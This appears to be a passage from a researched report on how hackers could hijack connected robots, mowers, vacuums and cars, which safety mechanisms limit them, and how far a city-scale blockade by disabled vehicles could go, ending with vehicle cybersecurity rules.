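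Azdoufal could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on the microphones and draw floor plans of the rooms. He reported the flaw to The Verge instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it within days through automatic patches. Tatar (2026) had noted the patches by 18 February in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*. TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000 DJI devices, which may include products other than vacuums.

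The published details mostly concern cameras and maps, so the evidence for the whole fleet supports a grade of "watch". Hollister writes that thousands of the vacuums also began to follow Azdoufal's commands. If so, he could presumably have steered other people's machines as he meant to steer his own. But a vacuum cleaner is light and low, so the most it could do is trip someone.

In both the Yarbo and DJI cases, a server failed to check ownership, and the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. In September 2026, researchers reported 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some of them allowed an outsider to take control of a machine, according to *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026). Outsiders could also have obtained the details of about 337,000 customer accounts, but nobody has shown how many mowers an intruder could have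 driven.

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that Azdoufal later found about 1.1 million baby monitors and security cameras, in 118 countries, that strangers could view because they shared the same weak default passwords. These devices far outnumber the mowers, but they give an attacker only information, such as video and customers' personal details and locations, and no physical force.

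### Robots that infect other robots

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes robot dogs and humanoid robots that cost far less than most competitors. Its older Go1 dog had a server flaw like those above. Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone who came across a certain web service could see the dogs' locations and, if a dog was online, watch through its cameras without logging in. If the owner had kept the default password on the dog's onboard computer, an outsider could take full control, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

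In September 2025 the same two researchers published a flaw in Unitree's newer robot dogs and humanoids that attackers could exploit over Bluetooth. Owners use a phone to send a new robot their home Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. The robots didn't properly check who was sending this information, and they all relied on the same secret keys, so a stranger within range could send a message that gave full control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then use its own Bluetooth radio to find and infect others nearby, which makes a worm possible. TechSpot had already reported in August 2024 that hacked Ecovacs vacuum cleaners could pass an attack to nearby robots.

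Security researchers then demonstrated a version of it on a stage in Shanghai. They took over one Unitree humanoid, used it to take over a second one nearby, and had a robot knock down a dummy. This showed that a takeover can pass between two robots in a setting the researchers had prepared, but it provides no evidence about how well a worm would spread among strangers' robots.

Unitree's Bluetooth connection was still a weak point a year later. On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack that gives anyone within Bluetooth range full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid without a password or pairing. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that it worked on the robot's EDU version with software up to version 1.5.2. An intruder with full control of the computer could probably steer the robot, because the G1 keeps its own balance and the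 intruder only has to tell it where to walk.

Researchers have taken over single robots from nearby and, on stage, shown one robot infecting another. The idea that an infection could spread across a city and create a robot army is an inference from these demonstrations.

### How far a Bluetooth worm could travel

A worm that spreads by radio needs another vulnerable robot within range. If the robots stand at random places, the average number of such neighbours is:

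neighbours = robots per square kilometre × π × (range in kilometres)²

Suppose a city of 1,000 square kilometres has 1,000 vulnerable robots, and Bluetooth reaches 30 metres. With one robot per square kilometre, each has an average of 1 × 3.14 × 0.03², or about 0.003, other vulnerable robots in range, so only about one in 350 could infect another. If the robots stay put, a worm could cross the whole city only if that average were about 4.5, according to the mathematics of random networks. That would take about 1,600 robots per square kilometre, or 1.6 million in the city. Even if an attacker extended the range tenfold, the average would rise only to about 0.3.

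Real robots tend to be clustered. A laboratory, warehouse or trade fair may have dozens in one hall, and a worm could quickly infect all of them, then stop spreading because no others are within Bluetooth range. It could get further if somebody moved an infected robot to another site, for instance when a rental company sends it to its next customer. An infected robot with an internet connection could receive further orders from anywhere, so Bluetooth range may no longer matter after infection.

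According to TechSpot, the United States has about 5,000 Yarbo mowers, or about one for every 2,000 square kilometres. A Bluetooth worm would rarely have found a second mower within range, but the server reached all of them.

A Bluetooth flaw is also harder to fix than a server flaw because each machine needs its own update, as each Jeep did. A robot that never goes online may remain vulnerable for as long as somebody uses it. Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company did not announce that it had finished most of the fixes until after they published in September.

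| Case | Highest grade the evidence supports | Robots within reach | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo mowers, 2026 | Steer, shown on two | Over 11,000 by the fullest count | 26 days from first report to cutting the remote connections, about two months for the main fixes |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 2026 | Watch, probably steer | Nearly 7,000 | Days |
| Unitree Go1 dogs, 2025 | Watch, and probably steer if the owner kept the default password | Dogs connected to the web service | Unitree said it shut the service down in late March 2025 |
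| Unitree dogs and humanoids over Bluetooth, 2025 | Trigger on stage, probably steer | Those within radio range, two on stage | About four months to the first announced fixes |
| Unitree G1, UniBLEed, 2026 | Probably steer | Those within radio range | Unclear, though it worked only up to a certain software version |

### Counting the flaws

Modern Robotics & A.I. also reported in December 2026 on a new database of robot flaws, most of which an attacker can use without touching the machine. News reports the same week described a flaw in Shark vacuum cleaners that let strangers control other people's machines, and a military-style robot dog that an outsider could hijack. Makers had fixed some of the flaws reported that week but had no fix yet for others.

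The database supports the view that robots are poorly defended, but the share of flaws that can be exploited without touching the robot is easy to misread. Some of these attacks, such as UniBLEed, still require the attacker to be close to the robot. The database also contains only flaws that researchers chose to look for, and they may start with robots that have a radio or an internet connection because they can test those from a desk.

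Counting flaws also leaves out the differences between robots. A hijacker can steer a mower off the lawn, but usually can't get a vacuum cleaner past the front door. A factory arm may be stronger than either, but it is normally bolted to the floor, so a hijacker could use its strength only on whatever is within its reach.

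## What inside the machine stops a hijacker?

The best protection inside a machine is a part with no software to change, such as a steering column that a driver can hold or a stop button that cuts the motor's power through a wire. Engineers fitted most of these parts to guard against breakdowns and human mistakes, not attackers, but the parts still limit a hijacker, usually by stopping the machine. Carmakers are now removing some of these protections by replacing steering columns and brake fluid with cables, motors and computers.

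### How engineers decide what to guard

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps a machine safe when its parts or software fail. The general standard is IEC 61508. The international body that publishes it defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2022).

Engineers following the standard list the hazards and estimate how often each would hurt someone without safeguards. If the risk is too high, they specify a safety function, which usually consists of a sensor, a controller and a part that acts. In one of IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

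They then decide how reliable the function has to be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. A function at level 1 reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Each higher level multiplies that range by ten, so a function at level 4 reduces the risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

frequency of harm with the function = frequency without it ÷ risk reduction

If an unguarded machine would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years. The function helps most if it runs on separate equipment, because a fault in the main controls then doesn't disable it too. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, adds that designers should first try to remove the hazard. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is too light to crush anyone, whatever its software does.

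Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers its early stage, in which engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and plan how to guard against them. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the people involved could avoid harm. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights failing on a winding country road at night. Engineers combine these ratings into a level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements, according to the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department. Before the standard's final adoption, the National Academies described it as a voluntary guide to makers' own processes.

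ISO revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few, a robot maker writes in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I robots have lower force and speed, while most industrial robots are in Class II and face stricter requirements, according to IDEC, a supplier of safety equipment. The American standards body ANSI also lists new cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect the safety of industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products, robots that serve the public, and police and military robots, so the standard doesn't cover a household mower.

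### What a hijacker runs into

In most cars a steel column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the power steering only adds to the driver's effort. UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008) contains the version of the United Nations steering rules that took effect in 2005. About fifty governments apply the rules, which require that a driver can override any steering assistance by deliberate action. If the power assistance fails, turning the wheel of a passenger car may take no more than 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kg. A later UNECE amendment sets a limit of 50 newtons for overriding an emergency steering system. These limits only help if someone is at the wheel. A driver who is awake should be able to overpower a hijacker who misuses the assistance, unless the hijacker has also changed the limits in the steering computer.

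Brakes are less reliable in this respect. In most cars the pedal still pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels, but a computer operates the anti-lock valves in those pipes, so an intruder who controls that computer can release the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal.

Limits on speed and force are a further obstacle if a separate controller enforces them. Under the 2005 rules, an automatic parking system must switch itself off once the car exceeds 12 km/h. The Jeep's computers had a similar limit on diagnostic messages. IEC also lists motor drives that restrict a machine's speed. A drive with a fixed limit will not exceed it, whoever sends the command. The protection is weaker if an update can change the limit, or if the controller gets its speed readings over the same network that carries the forged commands.

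Many controllers also run plausibility checks, which compare data that should agree. The Jeep's brake computer, for example, switched off collision braking when genuine and forged messages conflicted. A machine normally responds to a mismatch by doing less, so an attacker who tries to steer it can end up only stopping it. The check fails if the attacker can falsify everything it compares, for example by transmitting a complete set of forged satellite signals.

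While a machine with a hardwired emergency stop is running, a current flows through the stop button and holds closed the switch that feeds the motor. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, a spring opens the switch, and the motor loses power. The button stays down until somebody releases it by hand, and on a well-designed machine that person must then restart the motor separately. A remote intruder cannot close the circuit by sending the machine messages.

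A software stop can have the same red button as a hardwired one. Pressing it sends a signal to the computer, which orders the motor to halt and can later order it to start again. An intruder who controls the computer can therefore restart the motor, which Makris says is possible on the Yarbo mower. The person pressing the button can't tell which kind it is until somebody tries to undo the stop. Even a hardwired button only works if someone can get close enough to a moving machine to press it.

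The last protection is the failsafe for a lost link. The 2005 steering rules require automatic steering to switch off and warn the driver when the signals it relies on stop arriving. Such a failsafe helps against jamming but not against a hijacker who keeps sending valid signals. It may also help an owner who discovers a hijacking, because shutting down the fleet server stops the machines. But if the maker programmed them to finish their last task after losing the connection, they will keep going.

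### Why a hijacker has an easier time with a mower

To turn the Jeep's steering wheel, even at low speed, an attacker had to silence one of the car's computers and forge its messages. Makris didn't need to do this to drive the Yarbo, because remote driving was an ordinary feature of the product.

The 2005 regulation for cars did not allow general approval of steering controlled by signals from outside the vehicle, partly because it was unclear who would then be responsible for driving. The rule governed only what makers could sell, but it also left intruders without a ready-made remote steering function to misuse.

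A manufacturer could make a mower safer without removing the remote control. A bumper wired into the motor's power circuit would stop the machine when it touched somebody, whether the owner or a stranger was driving. With this bumper and a hardwired stop button, Makris could still have steered the mower across an empty lawn, but not over a person.

### An attacker is not a random fault

The IEC divides dangerous failures into two kinds. Random failures come from parts wearing out, and systematic failures come from causes such as software errors, human mistakes and electromagnetic interference. None of these causes is a deliberate attempt to make the machine fail, which affects the calculations.

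Suppose a machine has two identical sensors, each of which misses a danger once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently:

chance that both miss it = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

An attacker who can fool one sensor can probably fool an identical one in the same way, so the second sensor adds almost no protection. The two failures are no longer independent, because the same person causes both.

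The steering rules rest on a similar assumption, that only one failure occurs at a time. To approve a car that steers electronically, British officials look for an analysis of how it behaves after "any one of those specified faults", according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Assessing the compliance of Steer-by-Wire systems for Individual Vehicle Approval*. The assumption suits worn parts, since two rarely break at the same moment, but a hijacker can cause two faults at once or one that nobody specified.

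The car standard's ratings have the same weakness. A hazard that arises only in a rare situation gets a lower rating, but an attacker can wait for that situation. A hazard also gets a lower rating if the driver could avoid harm by braking or steering, but a hijacker might disable the brakes first.

Even without an attacker, design mistakes matter more than wear. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which about 65% of the primary causes were present before the system entered service. The largest share, 44%, came from the specification. Such mistakes may go unnoticed for years because the situation that exposes them never arises, but an attacker would search for them.

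### The attack on a refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, hackers attacked a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Its safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were separate computers meant to halt the process if conditions became dangerous. The attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached these controllers, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that they took over a workstation engineers used to program the controllers. From there, they installed malware now known as Triton.

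Triton could read and replace the controllers' programs. An American indictment alleges that it was designed to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, which would have let the attackers cause damage and injuries (U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). The indictment names a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, and the charges remain unproven.

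The attackers got into the safety controllers but did not cause an accident. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their programs. When the comparison failed, the controllers went to their safe state and shut the process down. According to the American account, this happened twice. The refinery lost production, but nobody reported any physical damage.

A check meant for faults thus caught an attack, which supports the view that safety engineering provides some security. But Triton seems to have failed because of a fault it caused itself, and malware that changed every copy of the program in the same way might have passed the comparison. Jeffries and colleagues expect the attackers to try again, and note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton could do what its makers intended. According to the indictment, the same group tried and failed to break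 into a similar American company in 2018.

The people who supported the refinery's safety system at first took the shutdowns for ordinary faults, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. Engineers who expect only faults may restart a machine that somebody is still attacking.

At the time, it was unclear how far the danger extended. Dragos, an industrial security company, judged in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the malware was too closely tailored to pose an immediate threat to other customers, and said that it used no flaw in Schneider's products. Jeffries and colleagues report that it did use a previously unknown flaw. The judgement about tailoring has held up better, and is consistent with how long researchers needed to learn each model of car.

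The refinery had not properly separated its safety network and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. Jeffries and colleagues recommend fixing both problems and using protection that an intruder can't reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays (electrically operated switches). A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, so the attackers would have had to enter the refinery to tamper with it.

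### Steering without a column

Cars are moving in the opposite direction. A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a computer controls the motors that turn the road wheels. UN rules have allowed this since 2005. Removing the steering column can protect the driver in a crash and makes it easier to build the same car in left- and right-hand drive. Brake-by-wire replaces brake fluid with electrical signals and motors.

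Regulators have answered the risk of failure with redundancy. If part of the system that carries the steering signals fails, the car must still steer as well as an intact one. If that system loses its energy source, the car must still manage at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with loops 40 metres across:

24 × 2 loops × π × 40 m ≈ 6,000 m, or about 36 minutes of driving

The car must also be designed so that nobody can drive it indefinitely above 10 km/h with a serious steering fault.

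The UN's World Forum, which writes these rules, voted 35 to 0 in June 2025 to clarify the steer-by-wire provisions, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R79*, 2025). In May 2026 its working party approved wording that confirms vehicles must still steer normally after a signal failure (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2026).

National rules vary in how much they prescribe. Under *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), the failure of a non-mechanical part must not prevent effective steering. Vehicles whose steering force comes entirely from a power supply must also be able to show the driver a warning of steering failures and defects. New Zealand requires no additional means of steering if the car meets the UN rules or an older European directive (NZTA's *VIRM* (2025)). Under China's standard, carmakers must document their protection, which can include duplicate control units, sensors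 or power supplies. All About Industries quotes a Chinese car site that calls this a move from mechanical to electronic fail-safe.

Brakes are following, and the UN working party has adopted amendments for electrical braking (GlobalAutoRegs' *Electrical Transmission Braking Systems (brake-by-wire)* (2025)). But in June 2026 the German carmakers' association (VDA) was still lobbying to have the revised steering and braking rules finished and in force by the end of the year. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Überarbeitung und Inkrafttreten der UN-R 79 und UN-R 13/13H* (2024), says the new technology can't be approved without them.

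Some vehicles will have no driver controls. In March 2026 the World Forum adopted changes that allow steering to be approved in automated vehicles that have no manual controls (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). In June it adopted UN Regulation 185, its first rules for approving automated driving systems as such, and a related global technical regulation (Awan (2026), in *Arnold NextG aligns Safety-by-Wire with UNECE ADS rules*). The proposal for the global regulation required makers to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on real roads, make a written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it after sale (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

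Redundancy may well make a steer-by-wire car as safe as an ordinary one when parts wear out. But it doesn't replace the steering column's protection against a hijacker, because two control units that run the same software and take updates from the same server have the same flaws. A backup would resist a hijacker better if its maker designed it separately and gave it no outside connection, so that no remote update could change it. This costs more and makes mistakes in the backup harder to fix.

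A hardwired stop is also harder to design for such a car than for a mower. A mower that loses all power simply stops on the grass, but a steer-by-wire car that lost all power on a motorway would also lose its steering, so something has to keep working until the car has stopped safely. If the computers that drive the car are also the ones that stop it, a hijacker who controls them can keep it from stopping.

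## What could hijacked machines physically do, and for how long?

Hijacked machines could block roads, and an attacker who could stop enough connected cars at once might close much of a city for hours or perhaps days. The machines could do far less of anything else, because most of those an outsider could hijack can't carry much or do skilled work, and the more capable ones depend on people to charge, load and repair them.

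### Blocking, colliding, carrying and working with hands

Any heavy machine can block the way by standing in it. An attacker only has to stop the machine, which is the lowest level of control that counts as hijacking. Cars and robotaxis are the obvious choice because they are already on the road. A consumer drone that stops working hovers or lands, and a stopped industrial arm holds up only its own production line.

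Colliding takes steering, or at least a badly timed trigger. How much harm a machine does depends mostly on its weight and speed:

energy of impact = ½ × mass × speed²

A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, and a 1 kg drone flying at 20 metres per second has 200. Cars are therefore by far the most dangerous of the common machines in a collision, apart from drones that carry explosives. They are also among the hardest to steer from a distance, as the Jeep and Tesla cases showed. A hard collision tends to wreck the machine, so an attacker can usually use each machine this way only once.

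Carrying means taking something useful to a chosen place. A robotaxi could bring luggage across a city, but somebody has to load and unload it. Warehouse robots move goods all day, but only on floors mapped in their software. Driverless trucks may matter more in future. Pony.ai, a Chinese company that also runs robotaxis, earned $18 million from its trucks in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*.

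The fourth kind of effect is skilled manual work, such as replacing a fuse, closing a circuit breaker or repairing another robot. It matters most to an attacker who wants to make a cyberattack last, because defenders recover by sending people to do this work. Few machines can do it. Industrial arms are strong and precise, but they repeat a programmed movement with a fitted tool, on parts that arrive in the same spot each time. Makers design humanoid robots for more varied work, but most current applications are still specialised and often need a remote human operator, according to a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

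### How many stopped cars close a road

Blocking traffic is the only effect that researchers have modelled for a whole city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates an attacker disabling many cars at once, but doesn't model how the attacker does it. The simulated cars follow one another and change lanes by standard rules that reproduce ordinary traffic. After 100 seconds, randomly chosen cars stop suddenly and the others try to get past.

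With disabled cars on a three-lane road, traffic either continued at a much lower rate or stopped completely, with almost nothing in between. It stopped in about 85% of the runs, but this doesn't predict how often a real attack would stop traffic, because the runs included shares of disabled cars up to 100%. The more useful finding is that the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how much other traffic there was.

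The researchers explain this by percolation, the physics term for scattered pieces happening to join up. Here, the disabled cars form an unbroken barrier. Unlike an ordinary jam, which builds up as cars arrive behind an obstacle, this barrier exists as soon as the cars stop, even if the road is otherwise empty.

On a two-lane road, a driver can pass one stopped car by changing lanes, unless another stopped car in the next lane is too close to leave a gap. Vivek and colleagues reckon that a car in dense traffic takes up 7 metres, so the driver needs at least 14 metres between the centres of the two stopped cars to weave between them. If the cars stop at random places:

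chance that one pair blocks the road = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L)

Here s is the 14-metre gap and L is the length of the road. For one kilometre, the result is 0.014 × 1.986 = 0.0278, or about 1 in 36. With six disabled cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs that could do it:

chance of a complete block = 1 − (1 − 0.0278)³⁶ ≈ 64%

Vivek and colleagues give about 60% for this case. Six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. Their general formula covers any number of lanes (ℓ) and any density of disabled cars per lane (ρ):

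P = 1 − [1 − ((s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L))^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

The final exponent is the number of possible combinations of one car from each lane, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that a given combination leaves a way through. An extra lane makes a block much less likely, because three cars have to line up instead of two. With six disabled cars per kilometre in each of three lanes, the chance of a block falls to about 15%. Shorter streets are also less likely to be blocked. At the same density, a two-lane street 100 metres long has about a 10% chance of being impassable.

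### Breaking up Manhattan

The researchers then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For each density of disabled cars, they closed streets at random, using the probability the formula gives for each street's length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another.

With up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small pockets of the road network were cut off, and drivers could reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere. At about 13, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and no large set of open roads connected the city. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked. Local disruption began at much lower densities. In one run with 2,500 disabled cars, more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were closed, although the city as a whole stayed connected.

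Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30% of the vehicles on them in medium traffic. The four largest carmakers each account for roughly 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculate that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts, and that disabling two makers' cars would almost certainly do so. If makers instead divided their cars among twenty separate networks, each with 5% of the connected vehicles, hacking one network would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city.

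Nothing like this has happened in any city, so nobody can check the result against experience. New York has at most about 30 traffic accidents at once.

### What the traffic model leaves out

Assuming random positions works fairly well. When Vivek and colleagues tested their formula on real drivers' positions, recorded in a project funded by the US transport department, it matched the data closely. But they assumed the cars would stop where they were. A driver whose engine dies can often roll to the kerb, which would leave more of the road open. Cars waiting side by side at a red light would make a blocked road more likely. The positions would also stop being random if an intruder controlled a robotaxi dispatch server.

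Their formula also overstates the damage on single-lane streets. With one lane, it gives a 100% chance of a block at any density above zero, even on a street where no car has stopped. If cars stop at random, a 100-metre single-lane street at the critical density of 13 has roughly a 73% chance of containing at least one stopped car. Manhattan's true breaking point may therefore be somewhat higher than 13.

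A larger problem is the assumption that an attacker could disable every car of a given make, since many cars have no built-in connection. According to Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast*, 20.5% of the world's cars had one in 2024, and 43% will by 2030. If Manhattan's traffic matched the 2024 average, stopping every connected car of every make would still fall short of the 30% needed in medium traffic, although it could be enough at rush hour. A connection also doesn't mean that the maker can stop the car. Most carmakers use it mainly for safety, convenience and entertainment services, according to research by the analyst firm Berg Insight reported in Fleetpoint's *Connected car installed base to reach 583 million by 2030*.

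Vivek and colleagues model only the immediate aftermath, with no tow trucks and nobody pushing cars aside. Moving one car a few metres is enough to open most barriers. The number of blocking pairs also falls with the square of the density. Removing half the disabled cars from the two-lane road in the example leaves 3 × 3 = 9 pairs and cuts the chance of a complete block from 64% to 22%. An ordinary car usually has a driver who can help to push, provided the wheels aren't locked. A robotaxi may have nobody aboard, and in San Francisco stuck ones have sometimes needed police officers or firefighters to step in, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

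If a city had 100 crews that each moved two cars an hour, they would clear 2,500 cars in about half a day, provided they could reach them. Above the critical density, they couldn't reach most of the cars at first and would have to work inwards from the edges. The model also leaves out crashes and the ordinary jams that form behind each barrier, which would slow the crews further. A partial blockage might last some hours and a fragmented city might take a day or more to clear, which seem reasonable estimates, but these are guesses. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, which involved hundreds of cars at most, lasted hours.

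### How many machines there are

Estimates of the number of connected vehicles differ by a factor of more than two. Berg Insight counted 338 million cars with an active built-in connection at the end of 2025. The analyst firm Omdia put the number of connected vehicles that year at 473.7 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Connected vehicle market to surpass 1 billion units despite upcoming network hurdles* (2026), and Transforma Insights (2026) estimated 876 million. Part of the gap probably comes from cars whose modems haven't been switched on. The lowest figure is the most relevant to an attacker, since a car can't receive commands over an inactive connection.

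Robotaxis are much rarer. Waymo has roughly 4,000 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September 2026. Waymo's San Francisco-area fleet is the largest single-city fleet in the Bloomberg figures listed by Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), with more than 1,200 cars in a zone of over 860 square kilometres, or about 1.4 per square kilometre. Even if each square kilometre held only 10 km of traffic lanes, a low guess for a city, that would be 0.14 robotaxis per kilometre of lane, about a ninetieth of the density that broke up Manhattan in the model. Stopping them all would obstruct some streets but would not close the city.

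Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Under IFR's definition, an industrial robot must be a "multipurpose manipulator", in practice usually an arm (IFR (2026)). These robots are the strongest and least mobile machines in the inventory.

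About 7,000 full-size humanoids, which IFR defines as taller than 140 cm, were sold in 2025. That count excludes consumer and military humanoids. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of them weren't doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the first customers, were testing a handful or at most a few dozen per plant. Bank of America's researchers expect 90,000 shipments in 2026, which would be a large increase even if they count more kinds of robot than IFR does.

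The table combines these counts with typical endurance and payload values, which vary considerably between models. The drone and robot dog entries are rough estimates.

| Machines | How many | How many are connected | Endurance | Payload | What they need from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with a built-in connection | 338 to 876 million in 2025 | About a fifth of all cars in 2024 | Hundreds of kilometres | About 400 kg | A driver |
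| Robotaxis | About 4,000 at Waymo, 2,768 at Pony.ai, more at others | All | Several hours in a city | About 400 kg | Charging, cleaning, remote advice, retrieval |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 sold in 2025 | Most, often only to a local server | Several hours; some recharge themselves | Tens of kilograms to over a tonne | Loading, mapped floors, repair |
| Consumer drones | Millions | Mostly by short-range radio | 20 to 45 minutes | Usually under 1 kg | Fresh batteries |
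| Small attack drones | Millions built each year | By radio or optical fibre, if at all | Minutes to about an hour | A few kilograms | Arming and launching, for a single flight |
| Large armed drones | Probably thousands at most | By encrypted links | Up to a day or more | About 100 kg to over a tonne | An airfield and ground crews |
| Industrial arms | 5 million in 2025 | Many, mostly inside factory networks | Unlimited on mains power | A few kilograms to over a tonne | Parts, tools, programming, repair |
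| Robot dogs | Probably tens of thousands | Most can connect | 1 to 4 hours | About 5 to 40 kg | Charging and repair |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Probably most | About 2 to 4 hours | Up to about 25 kg | Often a remote operator; charging and repair |

Very roughly, the common machines either can only block the way or are bolted in place, and the machines that can walk into a building and use tools number in the thousands, many of them in laboratories.

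### Batteries and chargers

An attacker who wants a robot to guard a door has to replace it whenever it recharges:

machines per post = (working time + charging time) ÷ working time

Keeping one post continuously filled takes two humanoids if each works for two hours and then charges for two. If every full-size humanoid sold in 2025 were working, in the right place and under one attacker's control, they could fill 3,500 posts. Keeping one small drone in the air takes four drones if each flies for 30 minutes and then charges for 90, and those four would make 144 flights over three days. Someone would have to change or plug in the battery after each flight, unless the drones had an automatic charging station.

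If the attacker has blacked out the city, mobile robots there have only one charge left, unless they can recharge near a building with a generator. Blocking a road is the only effect that can continue after the battery is empty, because a car needs no energy to stay where it is.

### The attacker's own blackout

An attacker who disables the phone network or the internet loses control of most connected machines, but leaving it running lets the defenders call each other and send out repair crews. A power cut also disconnects most of the machines, though with a delay, because phone masts often have backup batteries that last some hours.

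This dependence may change. Omdia and Berg Insight both mention satellite links as part of the next stage of car connectivity, and a car with one could receive commands while the local masts were down. But phone companies also plan to start shutting down their LTE (4G) networks in 2030. Omdia's John Canali, quoted in Cyprus Mail, warned of "vehicles that depend on connectivity but cannot attach to a viable network". Those cars would also be out of a remote hijacker's reach.

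A hijacker could store orders on board, as Shahed drones do with their routes, so that the machine keeps working without a link. But the attacker then can't correct it when something unexpected happens, so this method suits a drone on a fixed route much better than a robot that has to deal with people.

### Owners, patches and breakdowns

Almost every machine in the inventory has somebody nearby who can turn it off. A factory can cut the power to an arm, and the owner of a mower or a robot dog can usually take out its battery or wait for it to run flat. People may take a while to realise that a machine has been hijacked and isn't just faulty. Once they do, the attacker faces one defender for every machine. A moving car or an armed drone is harder to approach, but it also runs out of fuel.

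The maker can also shut out an intruder. This is quick if the intruder got in through a server and slower if each machine needs its own patch. Patches usually need a working connection, so a network outage that keeps the attacker out can also delay the repair.

Machines get stuck and break even when nobody resists them. In the San Francisco blackout, there were 63 known retrievals of robotaxis, equal to about 7.6% of the 829 in the area if no car was retrieved twice. If the same share of the remaining cars got stuck every evening and nobody retrieved them, half the fleet would be out of action after about nine evenings. The rate should be much lower in normal conditions, but conditions in a city during a cyberattack would not be normal.

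Humanoid robots probably wear out faster than cars. IFR lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to using them widely, and its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says they still have to match factory requirements for energy consumption and maintenance. Repairing one takes spare parts, tools and manual skill. An attacker without human helpers would need working humanoids to repair the broken ones, and would have very few to start with.

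## What do security rules and bans on foreign software change?

Security rules make it harder for outsiders to break into new cars through flaws like those in the Jeep and the Yarbo mower. American bans stop some foreign companies from supplying the software that connects cars to the internet. The bans address the worry behind Ruter's bus test, that a maker, or a government that can give it orders, will misuse access it already has. A patch can fix a flaw but can't prevent this misuse, because the maker writes the patches. Neither approach changes much about machines that people already own, and there is no good evidence yet that makers find or fix flaws faster.

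### What a carmaker has to prove

The main rule against security flaws in cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155. A carmaker must show a national approval authority that it has working procedures for finding, testing and fixing security problems, from the design stage until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

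The maker must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them and test the protection. The authority checks the documents, runs some tests on a vehicle, and must refuse approval if the maker's assessment left out any threat on the regulation's list. That list includes most of the methods researchers and attackers have used against cars, such as staff misusing a fleet server, tampered updates, forged satellite signals and devices plugged into the diagnostic port.

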